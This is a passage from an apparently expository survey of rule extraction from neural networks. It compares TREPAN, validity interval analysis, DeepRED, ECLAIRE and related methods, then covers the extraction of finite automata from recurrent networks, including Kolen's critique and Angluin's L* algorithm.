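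The fidelity scores can also be used to calculate how many of the network's errors the trees reproduce. All four tasks have two classes, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of the test examples and the tree on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. Both were therefore wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.8%, of the examples. This means the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives about 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease.

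Craven and Shavlik measured size in two ways, by counting internal nodes and by counting the conditions in all the tests:

| Task | TREPAN: nodes / conditions | C4.5: nodes / conditions | ID2-of-3: nodes / conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 / 20.8 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 15.7 / 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 / 23.8 | 11.2 / 11.2 | 12.6 / 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 / 36.0 | 155.0 / 155.0 | 66.0 / 455.3 |
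| Voting | 11.2 / 20.8 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 19.2 / 77.3 |

Craven and Shavlik concluded that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as those of ordinary tree learners, but that depends on how readable a large M-of-N test is. In his thesis, Craven prints a typical tree for protein coding that has only two internal nodes. One checks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the other whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a specific three-letter DNA word. Expressing the second test as ordinary conjunctive rules would take about 40 million rules.

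The thesis repeated these tests with more inputs per node and a higher size limit, and added two tasks. One was NETtalk, which predicts how to stress each letter of an English word. The other was diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where TREPAN described groups of 20 networks with more than 10,000 weights and biases per group. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% on promoters to 96.8% on voting. Promoter fidelity had risen from 85.7% in 1995, as the trees grew from an average of 23.8 conditions to 105.5. TREPAN was again more accurate than both tree learners, except on NETtalk, where an improved version of ID2-of-3 did better with a tree about five times as large.

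### Networks built by other people

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained without rule extraction in mind. One, by Andreas Weigend and colleagues, predicted the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark from 69 features. Its output was a number, so Craven used TREPAN to describe only whether the network predicted that the rate would rise or fall.

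The extracted tree had five internal nodes and 14 conditions, compared with 103 nodes for C4.5. On 216 days of test data, the network was right 61.6% of the time, the tree 60.6%, the improved ID2-of-3 59.3% and C4.5 52.8%, the same as guessing that each day would repeat the last. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a later article on this experiment, describes the tree as equal to the network in accuracy and better than trees learned from the data. But the tree was right on only two fewer days than the network and only three more than ID2-of-3, and none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

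The tree's fidelity was only about 80%, and it hardly improved after the first test. But simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned almost the same profits over time as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation is that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so tiny differences decided whether they counted as a rise or a fall. The tree captured the large movements and missed many of the small ones.

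The other network, by Robert Crites and Andrew Barto, controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. At each decision it estimated the value of stopping and of continuing, then chose the option with the higher estimate. Craven recorded 16,623 of its decisions during 30 simulated hours of downward traffic and extracted a tree with four internal nodes. The tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of decisions in new downward traffic, and on 90.8% and 91.9% in two kinds of mixed traffic not used in the extraction. As with exchange rates, most disagreements occurred where the network's estimates for the two options were almost equal.

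These scores cover only situations that arose while the network controlled the elevators. If the tree controlled them, its different decisions would lead to different situations, and Craven did not test how well it would perform in them.

Karim and Zhou (2015) report that Baesens and colleagues later applied TREPAN to credit risk, with very good accuracy compared with C4.5 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In *X-TREPAN*, Karim and Zhou also extended TREPAN to networks that predict numbers.

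### Which parts of TREPAN matter?

Craven removed parts of TREPAN one at a time and measured fidelity on the six classification tasks as the trees grew. Without M-of-N tests, trees with the same number of nodes were usually less faithful to the network. The effect was strongest on the promoters task, where a single M-of-N test matched the network better than a much larger tree of single-feature tests. However, this comparison counts a test with many conditions as one node, so it exaggerates how much easier the M-of-N trees are to read.

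Removing the extra inputs, so that TREPAN learned only from training examples labelled by the network, clearly reduced fidelity on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. It made little difference on voting or on protein coding, which already had a very large training set. On telephone faults, it raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven attributes this to the many known dependencies between that task's features. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it was learning partly from combinations of values that do not occur in practice.

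Drawing inputs uniformly, regardless of how common they are, was considerably worse on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults. The choice of inputs can therefore matter more than their number, and a poor choice can be worse than no extra inputs. On these tasks, the separate estimates for lower nodes made no visible difference to fidelity. Expanding the best node first didn't either, although it lets the user choose the exact size of the tree.

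### Proving rules with validity intervals

However many inputs TREPAN samples, the sample cannot establish how the network classifies the rest. Craven cites Nader Bshouty's 1993 proof that an algorithm can learn any decision tree over true-or-false features exactly if it can also make equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed model matches the network everywhere and return a counterexample if it does not. The proof is of limited help because the time this takes depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly, which may be enormous.

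*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) presented validity interval analysis (VIA), a way to prove individual rules. VIA gives each unit a range within which its output must lie, and narrows these ranges. To prove that the network assigns every input in a region to a certain class, VIA assumes that the network gives a different answer somewhere in the region. If narrowing the ranges leaves some unit with no possible value, the assumption is false and the rule holds for every input in the region.

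VIA handles one layer of weights at a time. Because the activation function always rises, VIA can convert each unit's output range into a range for its net input. All the constraints between the two layers are then linear, so VIA can tighten each range with linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that linear constraints allow. VIA works forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs, repeating both passes as the ranges shrink.

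A toy network shows why the backward pass helps. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units that compute x and 1 − x, and an output that adds them, so the output is always 1. Suppose the rule to prove is that the output is always above 0.5. An earlier method of Gallant's works only forwards, so it allows each hidden unit any value from 0 to 1 and the output any value from 0 to 2, and the proof fails. VIA starts by assuming that the output is at most 0.5. Neither hidden unit can then exceed 0.5, so x must be 0.5. But that input gives an output of 1, which contradicts the assumption and proves the rule.

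VIA can miss valid rules because it does not track how hidden units vary together. Suppose the toy network has two inputs and three hidden units, which compute x₁, x₂ and 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2. If the output adds the first two to twice the third, it is always 2. But VIA cannot prove that the output is above 1.9, because each hidden unit can be 0 for some input and VIA allows for all three being 0 at once, which no input produces. For the same reason, VIA may accept only a narrower version of a valid rule.

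Thrun tested VIA on a network that had learned how the position of a robot arm depends on the angles of its five joints. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Thrun started from random joint positions and widened the range of each angle as long as VIA could prove the network's answer stayed the same. One starting position produced a very general rule, covering 17.1% of all possible joint positions: the arm is safe whenever the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°.

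Such rules became rarer as the uncovered positions got closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of joint positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and even 10,000 covered only 84.4%. Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which does not fit these figures. No finite set of rules of this form can cover every position, because the boundary is curved and each rule describes a box.

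*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an ideal rule set as one that is always correct and covers the network's behaviour on every input. TREPAN's trees give an answer for every input, though some of the answers are wrong, while VIA's rules are always correct about the network but don't cover every input. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both accurate and compact.

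Karim and Zhou class both VIA and TREPAN as pedagogical, and Zilke's thesis on rule extraction also puts VIA in that group. VIA's rules do connect inputs directly to outputs, but VIA uses every weight in the network to produce them, so it could not work on a black box. The usual labels treat looking inside the network and describing it unit by unit as one property, but VIA does only the first.

### MofN-SWS against TREPAN

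Craven's thesis also compares the two approaches directly by running TREPAN and MofN-SWS, the version of MofN for ordinary networks, on the same networks. To make the weights cluster, MofN-SWS relies on soft weight-sharing, a training technique by Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton, which minimizes

λE − Σᵢ log(Σⱼ πⱼpⱼ(wᵢ)).

E is the error on the training examples, and λ sets its importance relative to the second term, which penalizes weights that lie far from any cluster. Each pⱼ is a bell curve that represents one cluster, πⱼ is that cluster's share of the weights, and wᵢ is a single weight. Craven gave each unit its own five curves. During training, the curves pull nearby weights towards their centres, and the centres and widths of the curves adjust to the weights.

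The comparison used the NETtalk and promoter datasets, with tenfold cross-validation. The networks were 87.0% accurate on NETtalk and 92.1% on promoters. Rules from C4.5 scored 79.9% and 86.5%, significantly below both extraction methods.

| | NETtalk: MofN-SWS | NETtalk: TREPAN | Promoters: MofN-SWS | Promoters: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
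| Number of rules | 17.5 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Conditions, with trees rewritten as rules | 661.9 | 337.0 | 119.6 | 217.7 |
| Conditions, with trees left as trees | 661.9 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

TREPAN scored higher than MofN-SWS on accuracy and fidelity in both tasks, but only its lead in fidelity on promoters was statistically significant. Its clearest advantage was size on NETtalk, where its trees had about a ninth as many conditions. On promoters, the two methods' outputs are equal in size when counted as trees, but rewriting them as rules makes TREPAN's look almost twice as large because the top test is repeated in every rule.

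Craven concluded that TREPAN was the better algorithm. Two tasks are little evidence for a general ranking of pedagogical and decompositional methods, but the conditions did favor MofN-SWS, since the networks had gone through the training designed for it. That training turned out to matter less than expected. When Craven ran MofN-SWS on networks trained without soft weight-sharing, the promoter results were essentially the same. On NETtalk, accuracy was also unchanged, and the rules had about 108 more conditions. (The thesis gives the number of conditions with soft weight-sharing as 661.9 in one table and 616.1 in another, and the difference of 108 assumes the lower figure.)

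NETtalk may have been especially hard for MofN-SWS because the task has five classes and the method extracts separate rules for each output unit. An example can then match several sets of rules or none, so Craven had to put the classes in a fixed order and add a default answer. TREPAN avoids this problem because it uses only the network's final prediction.

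## Does unit-by-unit extraction still work in deep networks?

Most research on rule extraction has dealt with networks with a single hidden layer, as Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen noted in *DeepRED* (2016). In such a network, a decompositional method substitutes the rules for the hidden units into the rules for the outputs only once. Each additional layer requires another substitution, which can multiply the rules and add errors.

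Suppose a network has two hidden layers and one output rule, y ← s ∧ t. Here s and t are conditions on the second hidden layer, such as "unit 4 is above 0.3". Suppose also that every condition on a hidden layer takes three rules to describe, and that each of these rules has two conditions on the layer below. Any rule for s can combine with any rule for t, so the first substitution produces 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four conditions each. The next one replaces all four conditions, which turns each of the nine rules into 3⁴ = 81:

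| Rules written in terms of | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 |
| First hidden layer | 9 | 4 |
| Inputs | 729 | 8 |

A third hidden layer of the same kind would bring the total to almost 4.8 million rules. Some of these would contradict themselves or repeat others, and a program could delete those, but only after generating them.

Errors build up because the rules for a condition usually only approximate it. Each of the 729 rules relies on six approximations, two for the second hidden layer and four for the first. If each approximation is right on 98% of inputs and their errors are independent, all six are right on about 89%.

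### DeepRED and REM-D

DeepRED extends CRED, which Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a review from the same year as DeepRED, lists no other method for deep networks.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) describes how DeepRED works backwards from the output. DeepRED first trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the values in the last hidden layer, and converts this tree into rules. For each condition in those rules, it trains another tree to predict from the layer below whether the condition holds. It repeats this down to the inputs, then replaces each condition on a hidden unit with the rules that predict it. Hidden units no longer have to be treated as on or off, because the trees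 can split their values at any useful threshold. The trees learn from the units' values on training examples, so DeepRED does not analyse the weights as SUBSET and MofN do.

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) introduced an improved version, REM-D. It replaces C4.5 with its faster successor, C5.0, and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them. Both methods still replace one condition at a time, so their running time can grow exponentially with the number of layers and training examples.

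### How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE to replace whole rules instead of single conditions:

1. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE trains a tree to predict the network's answer from that layer's values, and converts the tree into rules.
2. For each of these rules, it records the training examples on which all the conditions hold.
3. It trains another tree to recognize those examples directly from the inputs. The resulting rules assign the same class as the original rule.
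4. It pools the rules from all hidden layers. A new input receives the class that most of its matching rules support, or a default class if no rule matches.

If one rule about a hidden layer is replaced by three rules about the inputs and another by four, ECLAIRE produces 3 + 4 = 7 rules. In DeepRED or REM-D, a single rule becomes 3 × 4 = 12 rules if one of its two conditions is replaced by three rules and the other by four. With C5.0 trees, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most linearly with the number of hidden layers and the number of units in the widest layer, and at most with the cube of the number of training examples.

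ECLAIRE gains this efficiency by relating each hidden layer directly to the inputs, so its rules do not show how one layer uses the results of another. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it decompositional, but it is closer to an eclectic method because it never describes individual units and uses the hidden layers mainly as extra representations of the data.

### What the ECLAIRE experiments found

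They tested ECLAIRE on six tasks, using a laptop and stopping any run after six hours. One task was artificial, two involved classifying breast tumours from the activity of about 1,000 genes, and two came from particle physics (MAGIC, with 19,020 examples, and MiniBooNE, with 130,065). The last was to recognize the 26 letters of the alphabet.

The pedagogical baseline, PedC5.0, trains one tree on the training examples, labelled with the network's answers. Each cell below gives fidelity, number of rules and running time, averaged over five test sets:

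| Task | Units in each hidden layer | PedC5.0 | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 64, 32, 16 | 53.0% / 1 / 0.2 s | 88.2% / 3,337 / 116 s | 91.4% / 87 / 4 s |
| Tumour receptor type | 128, 16 | 93.0% / 22 / 21 s | 92.3% / 1,573 / 155 s | 94.7% / 48 / 61 s |
| Tumour tissue type | 128, 16 | 89.3% / 13 / 17 s | 89.4% / 71 / 129 s | 89.4% / 30 / 54 s |
| MAGIC | 64, 32, 16 | 85.4% / 58 / 3 s | 81.1% / 3,617 / 356 s | 87.4% / 396 / 58 s |
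| MiniBooNE | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.1% / 151 / 87 s | 87.3% / 1,183 / 2,981 s | 94.6% / 1,485 / 2,931 s |
| Letters | 128, 64 | 60.3% / 468 / 5 s | 4.0% / 13,144 / 1,577 s | 55.7% / 1,219 / 473 s |

DeepRED, also run with C5.0, stayed within one percentage point of REM-D's fidelity but always took longer. On the larger tasks, both methods finished in time only when their trees were very small. On the letters task, for example, REM-D could split a group only if it contained at least 30% of the training examples, which is far too coarse for 26 classes.

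ECLAIRE clearly improved on REM-D, but its lead over PedC5.0 was small. Excluding the artificial task, its fidelity was 0.1 to 2 points higher than PedC5.0's on four tasks and 4.6 points lower on letters. It also produced two to ten times as many rules and took about three to 100 times as long. Even the gains are uncertain, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used results on the test data to choose the size limit for each method's trees. PedC5.0 is also a weak representative of pedagogical methods because, unlike TREPAN, it does not query the network on new inputs.

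On the letters task, the choice of tree learner mattered more than whether the method looked inside the network. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, another standard tree learner, the pedagogical baseline's score rose from 60.3% to 85.2%. ECLAIRE reached 85.3% with more than three times as many rules as the baseline. A variant that also learned rules directly from the inputs reached 88.8% but needed about 4,800 rules.

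The artificial task shows when hidden layers do help. An example belongs to the class if exactly one of its first two features is above 0.5, and the other eight features are irrelevant. Neither relevant feature predicts the class on its own, since half the examples belong to the class whether that feature is above or below 0.5. A tree learner that adds one test at a time therefore finds no good first test, and PedC5.0 put every example in the same class. But a hidden unit can respond to one part of the pattern, such as a high first feature with a low second one. A tree can learn to recognize that part from the inputs, because each of the two features on its own helps predict whether the unit responds.

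### Exact rules for small networks

Hidden units in modern networks usually use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs the net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so they are not even approximately on or off. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) handles such units exactly by recording a linear formula for each region of the inputs. For example, it might record that if the colour is red, a unit's output is 3 plus the size score. The method substitutes these formulas into the next layer to get new linear formulas, and it splits a region whenever a unit switches on or off inside it.

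If all the features are categorical, the resulting rules match the network on every possible input. Lal and Mithal tested the method only on small networks, with hidden layers of six and three units. Describing the positive answers exactly took 182 rules for a task about cars, 280 for nursery admissions, 2,064 for contraceptive use and 12,802 for predicting income, although the income training data contained only 1,793 distinct positive cases.

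They then kept only the rules that covered at least one training example. This reduced the income rules to 553, with 99.2% fidelity, and 98.2% on test examples that the network got wrong. For cars, the same reduction left fidelity at 94.5% overall but only 53.8% on the network's mistakes, because reproducing many of those mistakes required the discarded rules.

### Which layers have short descriptions?

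Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how well short rules could describe each layer separately, without using substitution. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so each filter checks for the same pattern at every position.

To describe a unit, their method first picks a threshold that separates its high values from its low ones, and does the same for each of its inputs. It sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every M-of-N rule that uses the N most heavily weighted inputs. For n inputs, this means testing roughly n² rules instead of an exponential number. The method chooses the rule with the lowest value of

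error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. Complexity depends on how many conditions the rule would have if someone wrote it out as conjunctive rules, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. A larger β favors simpler rules. For one unit that looked at a small patch of a clothing image, the method found a 5-of-13 rule with an error of 2.5%, a 3-of-4 rule with 4.3% and a single condition with 13%. (The paper prints these as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but it appears to have added percent signs to fractions, as it does elsewhere.)

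The main test used three networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. In the two networks trained in the usual way, only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate, with an average error of about 1.3%. The layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe with rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many of its inputs are each too weak to belong in a rule but together are strong enough to change the result.

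The third network learned its first three layers by compressing and reconstructing images without labels. Its 128-unit layer was easier to describe than the same layer in the other networks, but no rule of any length described its output layer accurately. (The paper's abstract nevertheless counts this kind of network among the successes.) So how a network learns affects which of its layers have short descriptions.

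Even the good results are modest. For a unit that stands for one digit out of ten, a rule that always answered "no" would be right about 90% of the time. The conditions also refer to hidden units, so a reader learns which few units determine the answer but not what they detect. Because each layer received its input values from the real network, the scores leave out the errors that would build up from chaining the rules together.

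Another experiment used 1,000 digit images altered to fool the network, which misclassified all of them. Replacing the output layer with the most accurate M-of-N rules classified 376 of them correctly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means the rules disagreed with the network on at least those 376 images.

### Training a network to be readable as logic

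Someone who can choose how to train the network may be able to avoid approximation. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are simple arithmetic:

not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

A unit can compute logical operations such as "and" and "or" exactly if its weights are all −1, 0 or 1, its bias is a whole number, and its activation function cuts off the output at 0 and 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives "and" and a bias of 0 gives "or". If every unit has a suitable bias, the network is a logical formula, and extracting it loses no information.

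Even when a unit's weights are whole numbers, the extracted formula may be an approximation. For example, a unit with a bias of −1 and three true-or-false inputs, each with weight 1, computes "at least 2 of 3", which is neither the "and" nor the "or" of its inputs. For such units, the extraction procedure searches for the closest combination of two-input operations.

To handle deeper networks, Leandro adds residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and merge it with the output. Each merging unit has two inputs of weight 1, so it computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. Units in the layers between merging units are not guaranteed to compute either operation.

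Leandro compared three ways of pushing the weights to whole numbers, with ten runs each on six small data sets. Only one combination of method and data set produced a formula that was exact throughout. The formula used two conditions, one on body shape and one on jacket colour, and reached 97.2% accuracy on one of the MONKS problems. The method that produced it did not always reach whole-number weights, and on breast cancer data it never did. The method with the best overall accuracy always reached them, but averaged only 57% to 70% across the six data sets. On heart disease it scored 60.7%, about the same as predicting that every patient is healthy.

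One heart disease formula did much better, with 85.0% accuracy using five of the 22 features. It came from the third method, but the paper's table reports 60.0% accuracy for all ten runs of that method, so the formula can't have come from one of them. The training method that produced the exact formula also becomes impractical for very large networks, and all the experiments have only two classes.

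The formula, like rules learned directly from data, does not explain a network already in use. *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017) starts with an existing network and retrains it to make its rules easier to extract. As with NeuroRule, the rules describe the altered network rather than the original.

### Fewer rules from a redesigned network

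*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the original network, here with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The new network's activation functions are adjustable curves, and the method divides each curve into ranges at points such as its peaks and valleys. Each rule requires one or more units in the first hidden layer to be within certain ranges. The method chooses rules by how many training examples they cover and how consistently those examples belong to one class. Inputs that no rule covers go to a small decision tree.

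On MAGIC, this took 44 rules with an average of 1.9 conditions, compared with ECLAIRE's 396 rules and 3.8 conditions, for almost the same accuracy (84.4% against 84.6%). Each condition is harder to read, however, because it restricts a weighted sum of up to three features instead of a single feature. Fidelity was 91.8%. (The paper gives ECLAIRE's fidelity on MAGIC as 89.4%, but that is its score on tumour tissue type. On MAGIC it was 87.4%.)

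The method avoids the problem of depth by using rules that refer only to first-layer units, whose net inputs are weighted sums of the original features. A transformer's feed-forward layers receive vectors that earlier layers have already processed, so the same step would not lead back to readable inputs. Gamal El-Din and colleagues put their activation functions into TinyBERT4, a small transformer, and halved the width of its feed-forward layers without losing accuracy on a sentence-sentiment task. They report no rules for it, and expect rules about its internal values to have limited meaning unless researchers first find directions in those values that represent recognizable concepts.

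## How are finite automata extracted from recurrent networks?

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so reading a string of 100 symbols is like passing through 100 layers. Replacing each layer's conditions with rules about the layer below would be impractical at that depth. But if the network's state keeps returning to a few recognizable situations, a finite automaton can give a short description of every step by listing those situations and how each symbol moves the network between them.

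Most experiments use networks that accept or reject whole strings. Researchers train them on a regular language, which is any set of strings that some DFA recognizes exactly, and then try to extract a DFA that accepts the same strings as the network.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with second-order networks. Each weight in such a network applies to a combination of a hidden unit and an input symbol, much as a DFA's next state depends on its current state and the symbol it reads. The hidden units have values between 0 and 1. The extraction method divides each unit's range into q equal intervals, so N units give qᴺ cells, and then builds an automaton:

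1. Start in the cell that contains the network's initial state.
2. Feed the network each possible symbol from there and record which cell it moves to. Every newly reached cell becomes a state of the automaton, which accepts if the network accepts there.
3. Repeat this for the new cells until no more appear.
4. Minimize the automaton by merging states that no further input can tell apart.

Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to accept strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by 3. Its hidden values start at (0.1, 0.3). They change to (0.9, 0.1) after one a and to (0.8, 0.9) after two, and return to the start after three. Reading a b changes nothing. With q = 2, the method splits each range at 0.5:

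| Cell | Hidden values | Next cell after a | Next cell after b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 0.1, 0.3 | high, low | low, low | accept |
| high, low | 0.9, 0.1 | high, high | high, low | reject |
| high, high | 0.8, 0.9 | low, low | high, high | reject |

The network never reaches the fourth cell, so the automaton has three states, which is the smallest number that works for this language.

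Real networks rarely return to exactly the same hidden values. If the values drift across the border of a cell, one state of the language appears as two or more cells, which minimization can merge. A cell containing hidden values that behave differently is a more serious problem, because the method records only the transitions of the values it reached first. With q = 1, for example, the whole space is a single accepting cell, and the automaton accepts every string.

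The 2005 survey *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* breaks extraction methods into four parts: dividing the state space, generating states by running the network, building rules from the observed transitions, and minimizing the result. The methods differ mainly in how they divide the space. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, use equal intervals, while other researchers use a clustering algorithm such as k-means to group the states that occur in practice. Both approaches require someone to choose the number of intervals or clusters.

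Giles and colleagues suggest extracting automata with several values of q from several networks, and choosing the smallest one that keeps appearing. They tried this on a randomly generated 10-state language without looking at it first. Three of their four networks learned the 1,000 training strings within the time allowed. Two of these gave the same 10-state automaton, one of them for q = 2, 3 and 4, and it turned out to be exactly right. Other values of q usually gave automata with more than 100 states.

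The networks were wrong on a small number of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%, so the extracted automaton was more accurate than the networks. Ororbia, Xing and colleagues also found this in some cases in 2018. But a correct automaton reveals none of the network's errors. The MofN rules for DNA sequences have much the same limitation.

### Results on the Tomita grammars

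The usual test languages are the Tomita grammars, seven sets of strings of 0s and 1s that Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. The smallest DFA for each has between two and five states.

Giles and colleagues followed a network with four hidden units as it learned the fourth language, which contains every string without three 0s in a row. (The paper says "more than three", but that language would need five states, and the paper gives four.) The extracted automaton was small at first, grew during training, and then shrank. Once the network had learned the language, every value of q gave an automaton with four states after minimization.

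*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) compared several types of recurrent network on all seven Tomita languages. For most of the networks, extraction worked less well on the more complex languages.

### Does the automaton describe the network or the partition?

Kolen (1994), in *Fool's Gold*, objected that such an automaton may depend more on how an observer divides the state space than on the network. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Hidden values in the same cell of the divided space are close together, but they may still lead to different outputs.

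One of Kolen's examples is a system that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. Starting points of 0.200 and 0.201 give the same first seven outputs, but the eighth is B for 0.200 and C for 0.201. An observer who put both points in one cell would see that cell lead to different outputs for no apparent reason. Smaller cells only postpone the problem, because the difference between the two points doubles at every step.

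Recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Kolen ran a network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting points within a radius of 0.01. After seven steps, some were on the other side of the boundary that determines the output. After 50 steps, they had spread over all the values the network normally visits.

Kolen also argues that the partition can change how complex a system appears. In one example, a point moves around a circle at constant speed, and at regular intervals an observer writes "r" if it is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left half. If the point turns 50° between observations, it spends three or four observations in each half, so a run of r's is followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Recording many points with different speeds gives a language in which the two runs can have any length as long as they differ by at most one. No finite automaton recognizes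 this language, because doing so requires counting without limit. Dividing the circle into three parts gives a language that needs an even more powerful kind of grammar, although the motion is the same.

This example does not transfer directly to a network that accepts or rejects strings, because the network's output unit fixes the boundary between accepting and rejecting. An observer chooses only how to divide the space further. Kolen also concedes that none of this may matter to an engineer who wants the automaton and plans to discard the network. Giles and colleagues used their networks this way.

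Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the best reply for someone who wants to understand the network. Casey proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the smallest DFA for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that if the network does this robustly, its state space contains a separate region for each state of the DFA. Each region has some room around its points, and every starting point inside it leads to the same outputs. Hidden values may still move chaotically within a region without affecting the outputs. The regions therefore meet Kolen's own definition of a state, and sufficiently small cells will reveal them.

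Noise has a similar effect. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that even tiny random noise limits systems of this kind to what finite automata can do. Their proof is less relevant to a trained network running on an ordinary computer, where the same string always produces the same output.

Casey's result doesn't show that a given network meets the condition. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested whether networks with two hidden units that had learned Tomita's original training strings met it. They divided each network's states at its boundary between accepting and rejecting, then split any region where reading the same symbol, 0 or 1, led from different states to different regions. If this process ends with each symbol leading from any given region to only one region, the resulting automaton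 matches the network on all strings.

Blair and Pollack could only approximate the process on a grid of points, so they ran it at two resolutions. If a network computes a regular language, the size of the largest automaton should settle as the grid becomes finer. Otherwise it should keep growing:

| Language | States needed | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid | Outcome of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
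| 1. Only 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 | not needed |
| 2. Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 341 | 881 | still not regular |
| 3. No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 272 | 808 | still not regular |
| 4. No 000 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 states |
| 5. Even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 21 | 7 | not needed |
| 6. Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 states |
| 7. Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any may be missing) | 5 | 264 | 806 | still not regular |

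Three of the seven networks showed no sign of computing a regular language, even after 10,000 passes through the training strings. Blair and Pollack attribute this to the small number of training strings, which many languages fit equally well. The languages that are simplest for a network to learn are not necessarily the simplest for an automaton to recognize. As Kolen objected, any DFA extracted from these three networks is an approximation, and its size depends on how finely someone divides the state space.

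The networks for languages 4 and 6 became regular with more training. For language 4, this happened between one pass and the next. The weights moved by a total distance of only 0.004, but the largest automaton on the finer grid shrank from 2,564 states to four. The network classified every training string correctly both before and after the change.

Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, also observed that networks can become true finite automata if training continues long enough. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages. They had more success when training continued after the network had learned its language perfectly, and found that this extra training compresses the network's state space. Das and Mozer instead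 built clustering into the training, so that separate states form as the network learns. Like soft weight-sharing, this helps only someone who controls the network's training.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, needs no partition because it learns a DFA only from membership and equivalence queries. It keeps a table in which each row stands for a prefix, a string the automaton may have read so far, and each column for a suffix that could follow. Each entry records the answer to the membership query for the prefix followed by the suffix. If two rows differ, some suffix leads to different answers after the two prefixes, so the prefixes must lead to different states. L* thus applies Kolen's definition of a state directly, by experiment.

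Take the language from before, in which the number of a's must be divisible by 3. L* begins with the empty string, written ε, as its only prefix and only suffix. It also tries each prefix with one more symbol added, because it has to know where every transition leads. The language contains ε and b but not a. Since the row for a differs from the row for ε, a becomes a second state, and L* then asks about aa and ab:

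| Prefix | Followed by ε | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | state |
| a | reject | state |
| b | accept | same as ε |
| aa | reject | same as a |
| ab | reject | same as a |

Every transition now leads to a known row, so L* can propose an automaton, which has two states and accepts exactly the strings with no a's. The equivalence query returns the counterexample aaa, which the language contains but the automaton rejects.

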